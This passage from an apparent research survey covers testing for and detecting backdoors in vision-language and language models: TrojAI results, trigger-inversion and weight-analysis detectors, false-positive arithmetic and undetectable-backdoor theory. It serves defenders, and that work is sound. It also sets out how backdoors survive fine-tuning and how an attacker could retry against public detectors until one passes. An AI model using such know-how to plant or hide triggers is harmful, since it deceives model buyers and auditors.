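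Compressing a model by storing its weights at lower precision also changes it. When Wei and colleagues did this to Qwen2-VL, the patch's success rate at injecting text fell from 97.6% to 68.8%, but the model's captions also became nearly useless. The same compression hardly affected the backdoor in LLaVA.

Each repetition should use the same triggered inputs as before, with several answers to each if answers vary. The evaluator should keep the earlier results, because without them a low rate after fine-tuning could mean either that the backdoor faded or that it never worked. It also helps to give a clean model the same training, and to record any unusual failure on triggered inputs in case the target behaviour has changed.

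The final test has to come after the customer fine-tunes the model, which makes it hard to decide who should run it. The supplier may know more about how the model was made but doesn't have the fine-tuned version, and the customer who has it seldom knows of a trigger to test.

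## Searching for a backdoor without knowing its trigger

A customer who doesn't know of any trigger can still search the model for signs of a backdoor. Much of the evidence on how well this works comes from TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes detectors that did very well on some kinds of model and little better than guessing on others. Other researchers have built detectors for multimodal models, but if backdoored models are rare, even a fairly accurate detector will produce mostly false alarms.

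### How TrojAI tested detectors

The organisers trained 19,264 models and put backdoors, which they call trojans, in about half of them. The first rounds, in 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds added models that process text, locate objects in pictures, control simulated agents or recognise malware. The last rounds used language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

Most rounds used three sets of models. The organisers published the first so that teams could build their detectors. They kept the second on servers at NIST, the US standards agency, where a team could submit a detector about every 12 hours. The detector ran without an internet connection, and the team saw its score. Teams could use repeated scores to gradually tune their detectors to the hidden models, so the organisers used a third set to check for overfitting. They published fewer models over time, from about 1,000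 in the first round to 12 in the first language-model round.

Each detector gave a probability p that a model was backdoored. The organisers first scored these probabilities with cross-entropy, which for a clean model is −ln(1 − p). A detector that gave a clean model a probability of 0.9 received a penalty of 2.3, and one that gave it 0.999 received 6.9, although both had made the same mistake. Teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities, which improved their scores without making their detectors better at distinguishing backdoored models from clean ones.

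The organisers later switched to the area under the curve (AUC):

AUC = probability that a random backdoored model gets a higher score than a random clean one

Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUC doesn't depend on how common backdoored models are, it is convenient for comparing detectors, but a customer can't use it to work out how many alarms will be false.

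### Inspecting the weights

Weight analysis, one of the two main approaches, examines a suspect model's weights without running the model. It calculates statistics such as the weights' averages and extremes, and gives them to a classifier trained on labelled examples of clean and backdoored models. One team found that in a backdoored image classifier, the target class tends to have unusually large positive weights in the final layer, since the model has to assign that class to almost any picture with the trigger.

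The method is fast and sometimes very accurate. One version had an AUC of 0.99 in a malware round and checked the whole set in about ten minutes. In a later malware round its AUC was only 0.72.

Two rounds of tests on object-detection models show that a backdoor detector's performance can depend heavily on the models and datasets used. In the first round, which used two model designs and one dataset, a simple weight-based detector had an AUC of 0.96. In the second, which used various designs and datasets, the same method had an AUC of 0.52. The best detector based on trigger inversion, the other main approach, scored 0.96 and 0.93 in the same rounds.

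Weight analysis works best when all the models are modified copies of one original, because the detector can subtract the original's weights and examine only the changes. Models trained from different random starting points differ in many ways that have nothing to do with backdoors, including the arbitrary order of the neurons in each layer. Sorting the weights to remove that difference in order raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on a set of small digit classifiers, but lowered it from 1.00 to 0.80 on a set of street-scene classifiers.

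Accuracy also tended to fall as models grew, perhaps because a large model can spread the backdoor over many tiny changes. Attackers can also make backdoors by editing weights directly. According to Reese and colleagues, this generally takes far fewer examples than fine-tuning.

### Searching for the trigger

In trigger inversion, the detector runs the model and searches for a pattern that changes the model's answers on many inputs. Reese and colleagues call this arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as the models grew. A team led by Purdue University used it and had an AUC of at least 0.90 in all 12 rounds for which the final report lists its results. But trigger inversion did not work this well for every team. Another team's AUC fell from 0.71 to 0.65 and then 0.61 over three successive rounds of image classifiers.

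The search can be extremely slow because both the trigger and the target are unknown. In the first object-detection round, teams had ten minutes per model, but existing scanners needed about 50 hours on average. The Purdue team's detector met the limit by trying many possible targets briefly and continuing with only the most promising.

Language models are harder to search because a search can't adjust a word gradually, as it can a pixel's shade. BAIT, a detector for these models, looks for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. If an attacker has trained a model to produce one fixed sentence, the first word of that sentence tends to make the rest very likely, even in response to an ordinary prompt. BAIT tries each word in the vocabulary as the start of a response and checks whether the model assigns unusually high probability to one continuation.

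BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98 across 125 language models, compared with 0.61 for older methods that the team had adapted. But BAIT probably depends on the attacker wanting the model to output a fixed sentence, because a backdoor that makes a model comply with any harmful request has no single output to find.

TrojAI also produced a detector for multimodal models, called TIJO. The team tested it on the visual question answering models that Walmer and colleagues had released, some of which have a backdoor that activates only when a patch and a trigger word appear together. A search through images alone can't find such a backdoor, so TIJO searches for the image and text triggers at the same time. It looks for the image trigger in the outputs of the models' object detector instead of in pixels. TIJO raised the AUC on these two-part backdoors from 0.6 to 0.92. Current VLMs have a different design,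 so the result may not carry over to them.

### Clean models that look backdoored

False alarms were a problem throughout the programme. A clean model can learn a shortcut from its data, such as associating cows with grass, and a search for triggers will find the shortcut just as it would find a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts natural trojans. The birthday cake that Huang and colleagues found in a public CLIP model is probably another example.

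One way to tell a natural shortcut from a backdoor is to compare the pattern found by the search with the normal differences between two classes. Suppose the search finds a pattern that makes the model classify cats as dogs. If the pattern mostly changes the internal features that already separate the two classes, the shortcut is probably natural. Adding this check improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17% to 41%.

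The organisers also tried to make their models accurate and resistant to adversarial pictures, so that detectors wouldn't mistake ordinary errors for backdoors. Many models on public hubs weren't built with this care, so a detector may produce more false alarms on them than it did in TrojAI. Some of those alarms would still be useful, because an attacker can also exploit a shortcut that a model learned without anyone planting it.

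### Weaker backdoors and the programme's advice

The TrojAI organisers excluded unreliable backdoors from the rounds. In the first language-model round, for example, every trigger had to succeed more than 95% of the time. The organisers later tested the detectors on some of the rejected models.

Weaker backdoors in question-answering models lowered the median AUC by less than 0.05. With the language models, however, four detectors had an AUC of 1.00 on the original test set, but their results varied widely on 12 models with weaker backdoors, and the worst was close to guessing. Such cases are realistic because a weak backdoor can be enough for a patient attacker.

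The perfect scores also came from a test set of only 12 models. If half of them were clean, a detector that raised no false alarms on those six could still have a false-positive rate as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 39%

with 95% confidence.

Despite those scores, the final report describes language models as a "security crisis" and states that newer attacks make traditional detection obsolete and computationally infeasible. The scores don't contradict this, because TrojAI only began to explore language models, and a real attacker could use an abstract concept or the context of a conversation as the trigger. The programme also didn't test agents or advanced reasoning models.

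Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations using AI in critical systems have a dedicated red team or certification body test models before deployment. They advise against relying on any single safeguard and suggest combining checks on where data and models come from with input filtering and monitoring during use. Their results also support combining detectors, since combinations of detectors from several teams did better than combinations from one team.

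### Searching CLIP with unrelated pictures

*CLIP-Inspector*, from April 2026, shows how trigger inversion works on a multimodal model. In its scenario, a company pays a service to adapt CLIP to the company's own classes. The service freezes both encoders and trains a small network that adjusts the text prompt for each picture. This network can contain a backdoor.

The defender needs the model's weights, a list of possible target classes and about 1,000 unlabelled pictures. The pictures don't have to resemble the training data, and in the experiments none belonged to the classes under test. For each class, the search goes as follows:

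1. Start with a random, nearly invisible pattern and add it to a batch of the pictures.
2. For each picture, calculate the margin, which is the model's score for the suspected class minus its highest score for any other class.
3. Adjust the pattern to increase the average margin, keeping it nearly invisible, and repeat with the next batch until all the pictures have been through once.
4. Add the finished pattern to pictures that played no part in the search, and count how often the model chooses the suspected class.

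For a clean class, such a short search usually finds a pattern that rarely works. For the target class, the backdoor provides a shortcut, so the margin grows quickly and the pattern works on most pictures. In one backdoored model, the pattern for the target class worked 94.74% of the time, 66 percentage points more than the best pattern for any other class.

The detector combines the two signals in a score for each class c:

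S(c) = z_success(c) − z_loss(c)

Here z is how many standard deviations a class lies from the model's average class, and the loss is the negative of the average margin. The detector standardises these scores again and flags the model if any class scores at least two standard deviations above the average.

That is a low threshold for 50 classes. If the scores of a clean model followed a normal distribution and were independent, the probability that at least one would exceed it is

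1 − 0.97725^50 ≈ 68%

The actual false-alarm rate was much lower, so either the scores must be distributed differently or something else must be filtering them. The researchers mention a second condition in one experiment, where they disregard any pattern that works less than half the time.

### Where CLIP-Inspector weakened

The researchers tested the detector on 50 versions of CLIP, all with a ViT-B/16 image encoder and each adapted to one of ten datasets. Each dataset had one clean version and four with backdoors, whose triggers were a blended picture, a slight warping and two kinds of faint pattern. The detector classified 47 of the 50 correctly, with an AUC of 0.973. Two older methods had AUCs of 0.495 and 0.687, partly because they look for small patches.

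The detector's 94% accuracy is less impressive given that flagging every model would have scored 80%, since 40 of the 50 models were backdoored. It caught 38 of the 40, though it apparently named the wrong target class for one of them, and it falsely flagged one of the ten clean models. With only ten clean models, the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 45%.

All three errors occurred on datasets of aircraft types, textures and satellite images, whose classes are hard to tell apart. The researchers argue that a model with low accuracy wouldn't be worth attacking. But the clean satellite model was right 91% of the time on the classes it was trained on, and did badly only on new ones.

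They also tried a backdoor designed to ignore approximate copies of its trigger. They report that the detector still found it in eight of ten models. They don't count a ninth because the pattern recovered from it worked less than half the time, but the same was true of one of the eight, so a consistent count is seven. Making the backdoor ignore approximate copies also lowered its own success rate from 99% to 64%.

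The 50 candidate classes in each test always included the real target. A customer with 1,000 classes would have to search them all, which could take most of a day at the reported speed of just under an hour for 50. Searching with unrelated pictures also assumes that the backdoor works on them. The search might miss a backdoor with little tolerance for domain shift, such as the patch that Liang and colleagues planted with expressionist pictures.

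The detector also found backdoors in CLIP's image encoder in a small test with three patterns. The researchers did not test triggers that consist of a concept, and the detector doesn't search for trigger words.

### Searching a text encoder

*Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes AMDET, a detector that does cover text. It relies on a side effect of backdoors in text encoders. The trigger tends to attract most of the attention from the other tokens in a prompt, which makes the tokens' vectors very similar, with an average cosine similarity of around 0.8.

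AMDET searches for a vector, which avoids the problem of searching through separate words. It inserts the same vector near the start of many ordinary prompts and adjusts it until the token vectors in each prompt become similar and the encoder's output moves away from both its normal output for that prompt and the output of a trusted model given the same vector. The resulting vector can reveal the backdoor even if it doesn't correspond to any real word.

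The researchers say that AMDET requires no prior knowledge of the training data, trigger, target or application. But it does need the trusted model, and they use the official CLIP or an earlier version from the same family. Without the trusted model, AMDET found none of the backdoors, so a customer who has no trusted model related to their encoder couldn't use AMDET in this form.

Even OpenAI's official CLIP contains vectors that pass the first tests, so AMDET adds another. It changes the vector slightly in various directions and measures how the fit worsens. Around a planted backdoor, the fit usually worsens smoothly in every direction, while around a natural shortcut it worsens irregularly. In one experiment, a loose cut-off for this test caught every backdoor, but only 63.43% of its alarms were correct. A stricter cut-off caught 90.11% of the backdoors, and 78.41% of its alarms were correct.

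The main test covered 1,800 clean models and 1,800 backdoored models with triggers of one to 15 tokens. The attacker linked each trigger to either a target text or a target image. The table gives precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of backdoored models that the detector catches), in per cent.

| Encoder | Target | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Text | 87.30 | 91.67 |
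| CLIP | Image | 87.74 | 90.67 |
| LongCLIP | Text | 88.29 | 98.00 |
| LongCLIP | Image | 87.88 | 94.65 |
| SigLIP | Text | 100.0 | 79.67 |
| SigLIP | Image | 100.0 | 78.66 |

A scan took between four and seven minutes on average, depending on the encoder. AMDET was weakest on SigLIP, where it missed about a fifth of the backdoors. All the triggers were fixed pieces of text that worked in any prompt, so the results don't cover triggers that are in pictures or depend on meaning. The clean models are also a narrow sample, since the researchers made all of them by fine-tuning on COCO captions.

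### If one model in 1,000 is backdoored

A precision of 87.30% suggests that an alarm is almost certainly right, but this holds only if backdoored models are as common as they were in the test. The false-positive rate, which is the share of clean models that the detector flags, is a better guide. It follows from the other figures:

false-positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision × (backdoored models / clean models)

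Half of AMDET's models were backdoored overall, but the researchers don't give the number of clean models in each setting. If it was also half for CLIP with a text target, the rate was

0.917 × 0.127 / 0.873 ≈ 13.3%

Now suppose that a public hub has 100,000 such models and that one in 1,000 is backdoored. This share is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real one. The detector would flag about 92 of the 100 backdoored models and about 13,300 of the 99,900 clean ones, so the share of correct alarms would be

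92 / (92 + 13,300) ≈ 0.7%

In AMDET's ablation tests on CLIP, which used the same cut-offs, precision was only 75.65% and recall was 97.33%. With an even split of clean and backdoored models, that implies a false-positive rate of about 31%. At that rate, only 0.3% of alarms on the hub would be correct.

The SigLIP results had no false alarms, but if each setting had 300 clean models, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 1% under the 3/n bound. At that rate, about 93% of the alarms on the hub would be false. For half the alarms to be correct, the rate would have to be about 0.08%. Showing that it was this low would take about 3,800 clean models with no false alarms, roughly twice AMDET's entire clean set.

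A second detector helps if its errors are independent of the first one's. Two detectors as accurate as AMDET on CLIP would together raise the share of correct alarms to about 4.5%. But a natural shortcut could easily cause errors in both. One TrojAI team suggests screening many models quickly with weight analysis, then checking the flagged ones with trigger inversion. This would at least give the customer a recovered trigger to examine.

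If a model passes, the chance that it is backdoored falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 10,000, assuming the attacker didn't prepare for the detector. But AMDET's code is public, so an attacker could test models before releasing them. AMDET missed about 8% of the backdoors in this setting. If each new attempt had an 8% chance of passing, the attacker would need about 12 attempts on average.

### Screening the data instead

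A developer who has the training data can search it for poisoned examples, which may be easier than searching the weights. Huang and colleagues found that poisoned image-caption pairs stand apart from their neighbours, and reported in 2025 that their method could clean a dataset of three million pairs in 15 minutes.

Someone who buys or downloads a finished model rarely has the training data to screen. Wang and colleagues point out that pretraining and fine-tuning datasets are usually private. A supplier who shares a clean dataset may still have trained the model on different data or altered the weights afterwards.

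### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

Better detectors may not solve the problem completely. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors are infeasible to find, giving two results that rest on different assumptions.

The first applies to any classifier, but only when the evaluator can't see inside it. The backdoor works like a digital signature, which is easy to check but practically impossible to forge without a secret key. Even after testing as many inputs as realistic computing power allows, an evaluator will almost certainly not find one on which the backdoored model differs from the original. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist. It does not cover an evaluator with access to the weights, who might notice the part of the network that checks the signature.

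The second result holds even if the evaluator has all the weights and the training data. It covers only certain simple models built from random features, and it assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems. Goldwasser and colleagues did not prove that every backdoor is undetectable, or that an attacker could hide one this way in an ordinary VLM. TrojAI's successes are consistent with the theory because its detectors looked for backdoors that nobody had hidden with cryptography.

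Later work offers a partial answer by removing a backdoor without detecting it. Reese and colleagues credit Goldwasser with evidence that this can be practical. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved that a defender can sometimes correct a suspect model's answers by querying it on other, randomly chosen inputs and combining the results. An attacker can't control those inputs, so the trigger loses its effect. The proof requires the correct answers to follow a fairly simple mathematical rule, such as a nearly linear one. Nobody knows of such a rule for captioning photographs, so the guarantee doesn't extend to VLMs.

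## What the cases share, where they differ and how tests would have to change

The table compares the main experiments. Percentages are attack success rates (ASR), and the fourth column shows which of the usual test's six assumptions failed.

| Case | What changed between planting and use | Did the backdoor survive? | Failed assumption | Test that would have shown it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restyled pictures (Liang and colleagues) | Style of the images | Blended picture: yes (99.20%). Patch: mostly not (7.68%) | Same data | Several triggers on held-out kinds of image |
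| Unseen triggers (Feng and colleagues) | The trigger | 97.1% for selected variants, 75.0% for random ones, about chance for distant ones | Same trigger | Held-out triggers, with a separate result for each family |
| Mismatched questions (Zhong and colleagues) | Wrong colours became wrong objects, or the reverse | Mostly not (0.8% to 21%) | Same trigger | Several kinds of mismatch |
| Text backdoor, image input (*Under the Skin*) | Input type | In five of eight models, on 4% to 100% of photographs | Same input type | Altered pictures, with the same search on a clean model |
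| Three backdoors in CLIP's image encoder (Xiang and colleagues) | Application | Nearly 100% in classification, 0.01% in retrieval | Same application | A test for each intended application |
| Robot models (Zhou and colleagues) | Weights, through clean fine-tuning | INFUSE: yes (95.3%). BadVLA: partly (31.7%) | Same weights | A retest after the user's fine-tuning |
| Text-only agent (Hu and colleagues) | Weights, through three more training stages | Rose from 30.2% to 92.7% of requests, with 32 answers to each | Same weights | A retest after every stage, with several answers per request |
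| Object-detection models (Reese and colleagues) | The evaluator no longer had the trigger | One detector's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.52 between rounds | Known trigger | Withheld models of varied design |

The usual test would have overestimated the patch, which worked well on pictures in the attacker's own style, and underestimated the text agent's backdoor, which became much stronger during later training.

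### Why one backdoor can have many routes

In all these cases, the target behaviour seems to be tied to internal vectors that several inputs can produce and several applications can use. This also accounts for many of the failures, because a backdoor has no effect in an application that does not use those vectors, or on a picture whose other content outweighs them.

Other results support this. In *Under the Skin*, replacing more of the picture's vectors with the trigger's made the backdoor more effective for 12 of the 16 combinations of trigger and target. Feng and colleagues tested defences against their unseen triggers and found that changing the classifier's internal vectors generally weakened the backdoor more than cleaning up the input did, but often reduced ordinary accuracy more too. Zhou and colleagues found that the parts of the robot model that held INFUSE's backdoor changed 100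 to 1,000 times less during users' fine-tuning than the parts that changed most, which probably explains why the backdoor survived.

The account explains results better than it predicts them. An evaluator can't use it to predict which pictures a model will represent like the trigger, and none of the experiments tests one backdoor under every kind of change. Suppose a new trigger preserves 75% of a backdoor's success and fine-tuning preserves 32%. Together they would leave 24% if the two effects were independent, but nobody has shown that they are.

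### Where the cases differ

Backdoors vary greatly in how much change they tolerate, and not all of them keep working when a model is retrained or used in new conditions. A simple one called BadNet, planted in the same robot model as INFUSE, had an ASR of only 7.8% after clean fine-tuning. The mismatch backdoors were narrow even without further training.

The attackers also need different kinds of access. In the experiments by Liang and colleagues and by Feng and colleagues, the attackers only contribute training data, and Feng and colleagues' attacker doesn't know the model's design. The INFUSE attacker controls the base model before its release, and the one in *Under the Skin* needs the weights and the original trigger. A company that trains its own model and keeps the weights private therefore has to worry mainly about poisoned data, while one that fine-tunes a downloaded checkpoint also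 has to trust whoever published it.

Almost all the evidence comes from open models with at most about 14 billion parameters, and from triggers that the experimenters knew. These experiments can't show whether much larger commercial models would respond to a wider range of inputs than the attacker intended or would distinguish the trigger from similar inputs more sharply.

### A test design in seven steps

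1. Make a clean control. Fine-tune the original model on the same clean data, with the same settings and no poison, and run every later test on both models. Feng and colleagues do this for ordinary accuracy, which they compare with that of a benign model trained in the same way. *BackdoorVLM* has no such control.

2. Hold out some kinds of picture and question. These should include what users will actually supply. Keep the original kind as well, to check that the trigger still works at all, and report any overlap between the training and test data, since a few ordinary pictures in training were enough to keep the patch working.

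3. Hold out some triggers, and report each family separately. The families should include triggers that work only under certain conditions. Reese and colleagues describe image triggers that work only on one class of object, in one position or in one colour. If a trigger always works on one of ten equally common classes and never on the others, its average ASR is 10%, which an evaluator might dismiss as noise.

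4. Test each input type alone and in combination. For a backdoor planted through text, this includes checking whether the model responds to the trigger on the image side.

5. Test every application in which the model will be used. Record "not applicable" where a test makes no sense, and give the reason.

6. Repeat the tests after every later training stage, with the same inputs, and draw several answers to each input if the answers vary. The scoring should also allow for new forms of the target behaviour. Some of TrojAI's language models learned to end their answers with an advertisement, and they went on to write new advertisements suited to the user's question. A search for the wording in the training data would have missed those.

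7. Judge detectors on models that their developers have never seen, with clean models that had the same training as the backdoored ones.

The last step is the hardest to organise. Besides the models in its rounds, TrojAI accumulated 28,235 others that missed its accuracy criteria or were surplus. Its organisers found that many detectors were robust to changes in model design and source data but extremely sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, and to the model's accuracy and the kind of trigger. The finding about design and data is surprising, given how badly the weight-based detector in the table did in its second round. A set of withheld models should vary all of these factors, including design and data.

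Withholding the models also makes abuse harder. Xiang and colleagues recommend against releasing ready-to-use poisoned checkpoints for this reason, but outside researchers need such models to test detectors. In TrojAI, teams submitted detectors to run on the organisers' servers, which allowed testing without releasing the models.

### Reporting gaps and intervals

A single peak ASR hides how quickly a backdoor weakens. Suppose a trigger works on 288 of 300 of the original kind of picture (96%) and on 180 of 300 of a new kind (60%). The gap is 36 percentage points. With p₁ and p₂ for the two rates and n for the number of inputs in each set, its 95% confidence interval is approximately

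(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

which gives 36 ± 6 points. A paper that reported only the 96% would leave out the more useful number for anyone with the new kind of picture.

This interval covers only the variation from randomly sampling the test inputs. Another training run or trigger variant could give a very different result. Feng and colleagues therefore report the standard deviation across trigger variants, which shows whether a few variants account for most of the success. Evaluators also need a separate estimate of the variation between training runs, which requires training several models.

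Testing many combinations creates a further problem, because the highest of several hundred results probably owes something to chance. Evaluators should run the highest-scoring combinations again on fresh inputs before they publish a peak. Zeros need similar care. If a trigger never works on 300 inputs, its true rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. For that confidence to apply to 720 such results at once, the bound on each has to rise to about 3.1%:

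1 − (0.05 / 720)^(1/300) ≈ 0.031

### What the full design costs

Suppose an evaluator wants to cover five triggers, six domains, three input types (text, image and both), four applications and two training stages. Testing every combination takes

5 × 6 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 720 cells

and with 300 inputs in each cell

720 × 300 = 216,000 runs

If a run takes two seconds, that is 120 hours on one processor. Adding the clean control doubles the number of runs to 432,000, and drawing four answers to each input raises it to 1,728,000, which would take 40 days on one processor. A large developer could easily spread this over many processors, but the expense would be considerable for a small research group, particularly if it has to repeat the work for several models.

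Usually only some of the cells apply. Half of the 36 cells in Xiang and colleagues' main results were not applicable, and the same share here would halve the testing needed.

Altered pictures could push it up again. The search in *Under the Skin* allowed up to 500 attempts for each photograph, and it ran the model after each attempt to see whether the target behaviour had appeared. For 300 photographs, that is up to

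300 × 500 = 150,000 runs

in a single cell, or about 70% of the basic cost of the whole grid. The attempts themselves take extra computation. An evaluator could reasonably reserve such searches for a few cells and use the cheaper test of inserting the trigger's vectors elsewhere, as long as the report doesn't present the two as equivalent.

A much smaller design would start from the original conditions and change one thing at a time. That takes 1 + 4 + 5 + 2 + 3 + 1 = 16 cells, or 4,800 runs. It would find many of the failures in the table and is a sensible first pass for someone who can't run all 720 cells. It can't replace the full design because it would miss effects that depend on a combination of changes.

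### Locating the backdoor first

An evaluator who knows a trigger and has a trusted original model can reduce the amount of testing by finding which part of the model carries the backdoor. For a CLIP model, the evaluator can do this by swapping clean and poisoned encoders, as Xiang and colleagues did. Testing four combinations of encoders with five triggers and 300 inputs each takes 6,000 runs.

If only the poisoned image encoder reproduces the behaviour, the evaluator might test only image triggers, and only the two applications that use image vectors in this example. That leaves

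5 × 6 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 120 cells

or 36,000 runs. With the swap, the total is 42,000, about a fifth of the original number.

An evaluator can safely run fewer tests only if the diagnosis is right and complete. The swap locates only the backdoor whose trigger the evaluator used, and a second one could be in the text encoder. A wrong diagnosis might also lead the evaluator to skip a test that matters. Xiang and colleagues concluded that Bai's version of BadCLIP needs its tuned prompt, which would mean the backdoor can't work in applications that use only image vectors, yet they also report that it fully succeeds there. That score is doubtful, but only a test without the prompt could settle whether it is right.

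The shortcut is riskier for vision-language models (VLMs). Either the image encoder or the language model can hold a backdoor, so finding one in the encoder doesn't rule out another in the language model. A backdoor's location also doesn't show which inputs can trigger it, so an evaluator who finds a text backdoor in the language model should still run the image tests. Fine-tuning might change which component the backdoor depends on, so the evaluator should repeat the diagnosis after each training stage.

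A light check of the skipped cells would reduce these risks. Ten inputs in each of the other 600 cells add only 6,000 runs, for a total of 48,000. If the backdoor works half the time in one of those cells, the chance of seeing it there at least once is

1 − 0.5^10 ≈ 99.9%

If the backdoor works only 10% of the time, the chance of detecting it falls to about 65%. This check finds large mistakes in the diagnosis but can easily miss weak backdoors.

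### What a developer can test and a buyer cannot

The design assumes much more access than many customers have. The table separates a developer from two kinds of buyer.

| Test | Developer with data and weights | Buyer with weights only | Buyer with query access only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen the training data | Yes | No | No |
| Build a matched clean control | Yes | Rarely, without the training data | No |
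| Swap parts to locate a backdoor | Yes | Only with a compatible trusted original | No |
| Inspect weights or search for a trigger with their help | Yes | Yes | No |
| Try known triggers on new images and applications | Yes | Yes | Yes, where the service allows it |
| Retest after later training | After every stage | After its own fine-tuning | Only if it learns of the change |

TrojAI focused on finished models because many organisations get models from outside suppliers or public repositories and see little or none of the training data. But most of its detectors still needed access to the models' weights.

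A buyer that can only send inputs and read answers can still test its own kinds of pictures, its own application and any trigger that the supplier discloses. It can also search for very simple text triggers. Trying each word in a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 50,000 queries, which is feasible, but trying every ordered pair of words takes 2.5 billion. The buyer would also have to recognise the target behaviour, which is easy if the model gives the same apology in response to unrelated requests but hard if it gets one noun wrong in an otherwise accurate caption.

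Poorly made backdoors sometimes reveal their triggers. One trigger in TrojAI's text models was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer". Reese and colleagues report that a model would complete the phrase from the word "mercury" alone, because the words had appeared together so often in its backdoor training. The organisers then moved to less obvious ways of planting triggers, and a buyer should expect a competent attacker to do the same.

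Query access also has a firm limit, which Goldwasser and colleagues proved. A hosted service can change its model without the buyer's knowledge, so the buyer should at least repeat a small fixed set of tests regularly. For anything more, the buyer has to rely on the supplier's results. It could ask for these as a condition of purchase, including the clean control's results and the reason for each "not applicable".

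### How researchers test at present

Few published studies come close to this design. *Meta-Research on Backdoors* (Peellawalage, Dibbo and Vhaduri, 2026) surveyed 16 papers on multimodal backdoors. Fourteen used custom or private datasets that didn't overlap, and two reused an earlier dataset unchanged. Only a quarter of the papers justified their assumptions about what the attacker could do, and fewer than a fifth tested robustness outside their main threat setting.

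The percentages are a rough guide. The survey doesn't explain how it chose the papers or list the result for each one, and it apparently counts defences and a benchmark along with the attacks. It also counts selections from public collections such as COCO as custom datasets, although two studies that draw different samples from COCO are much easier to compare than two that use private data.

The survey's main example is BadCLIP. According to Peellawalage and colleagues, some defences seem to reduce this attack's success to almost nothing while others have little effect. In the figures they cite, the attack succeeds 89.70% of the time against CleanCLIP but 2.76% of the time against RVPT, which trains only 0.27% of the model's parameters. They attribute the conflicting claims to differences in datasets and prompts. They say most of the reported gains disappear when the data and prompts are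 identical, but give no measurements to support that.

Their explanation also leaves out the simpler possibility that some of the contradiction may come from confusing two attacks that are both called BadCLIP. The survey's example treats them as one, but they work in different ways, so there is no reason to expect the same defence to work equally well against both.

Peellawalage and colleagues recommend fixed public datasets, explicit threat models, tests of new defences against old attacks, evaluation at several training stages, and shared measures averaged over several runs. These would make papers easier to compare. But teams can tune their methods to a fixed public test, as happened with TrojAI's detectors, so the field also needs withheld models. The survey's recommendations don't include withheld models or a clean control with the same fine-tuning.

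### What official guidance asks for

NIST, the US standards agency, published *Adversarial Machine Learning* in 2025 as voluntary guidance on terms, attacks and mitigations. It classifies attacks by the stage of learning they target and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Researchers who used these categories would resolve much of the problem the survey found with unstated threat models. For backdoors, the guidance covers cleaning the training data, reconstructing triggers and inspecting models. It doesn't specify how many domains or triggers evaluators should test, or what result counts as a pass.

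Article 15 of the EU AI Act is legally binding, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, their security measures must include ways to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data or pre-trained components, which covers both poisoned datasets and tampered checkpoints. The lifecycle requirement is a good argument for testing again after fine-tuning.

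The article doesn't define a backdoor test or set a maximum ASR. Instead, it requires the European Commission to encourage later work on benchmarks and measurement methods. Until there is an agreed method, a supplier might present a test that uses a known trigger under the original conditions as evidence of compliance. The article also applies to the finished high-risk system, so it doesn't by itself require someone who uploads a checkpoint to a public hub to test that checkpoint.

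### Whether provenance controls would work better

A sceptic might say that testing is a poor substitute for knowing where a model came from. If developers recorded the origin of their data and signed their checkpoints, customers could reject any file altered before it reached them. Checking a file against its published hash takes seconds and doesn't require knowing the trigger. It would also catch the replaced web images that Carlini and colleagues studied. Testing cannot offer a similar guarantee, because a clean result does not rule out a trigger that nobody tried.

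This is a strong argument for checking provenance first, but a weaker one for skipping other tests. A signature shows that a file is the one its publisher released, but not that the publisher trained the model honestly. INFUSE's attacker could release the poisoned model with a valid signature. Provenance checks also don't help with unintended triggers, such as the birthday cake in Conceptual Captions, because nobody tampered with anything.

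Complete records are unrealistic too. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet the public datasets and pre-trained models it uses. They add that a model trained in-house can still contain a backdoor, because developers can't check every example in the large datasets that modern systems need.

Provenance can also make testing more useful by showing where to look. In the earlier example, in which one model in 1,000 was backdoored, only about 0.7% of a detector's alarms were correct. Suppose instead that a customer scans only models of unknown origin, and that one in 20 of those is backdoored. With the same detector, the share of correct alarms is

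(0.05 × 0.917) / (0.05 × 0.917 + 0.95 × 0.133) ≈ 27%

The one in 20 is only an illustration, but whenever the provenance check concentrates the backdoored models in a smaller group, they make up a larger share of that group. Good records also allow tests that are impossible on a file of unknown origin. A customer who knows exactly which public model a checkpoint came from can get the original, compare the two and swap their parts.
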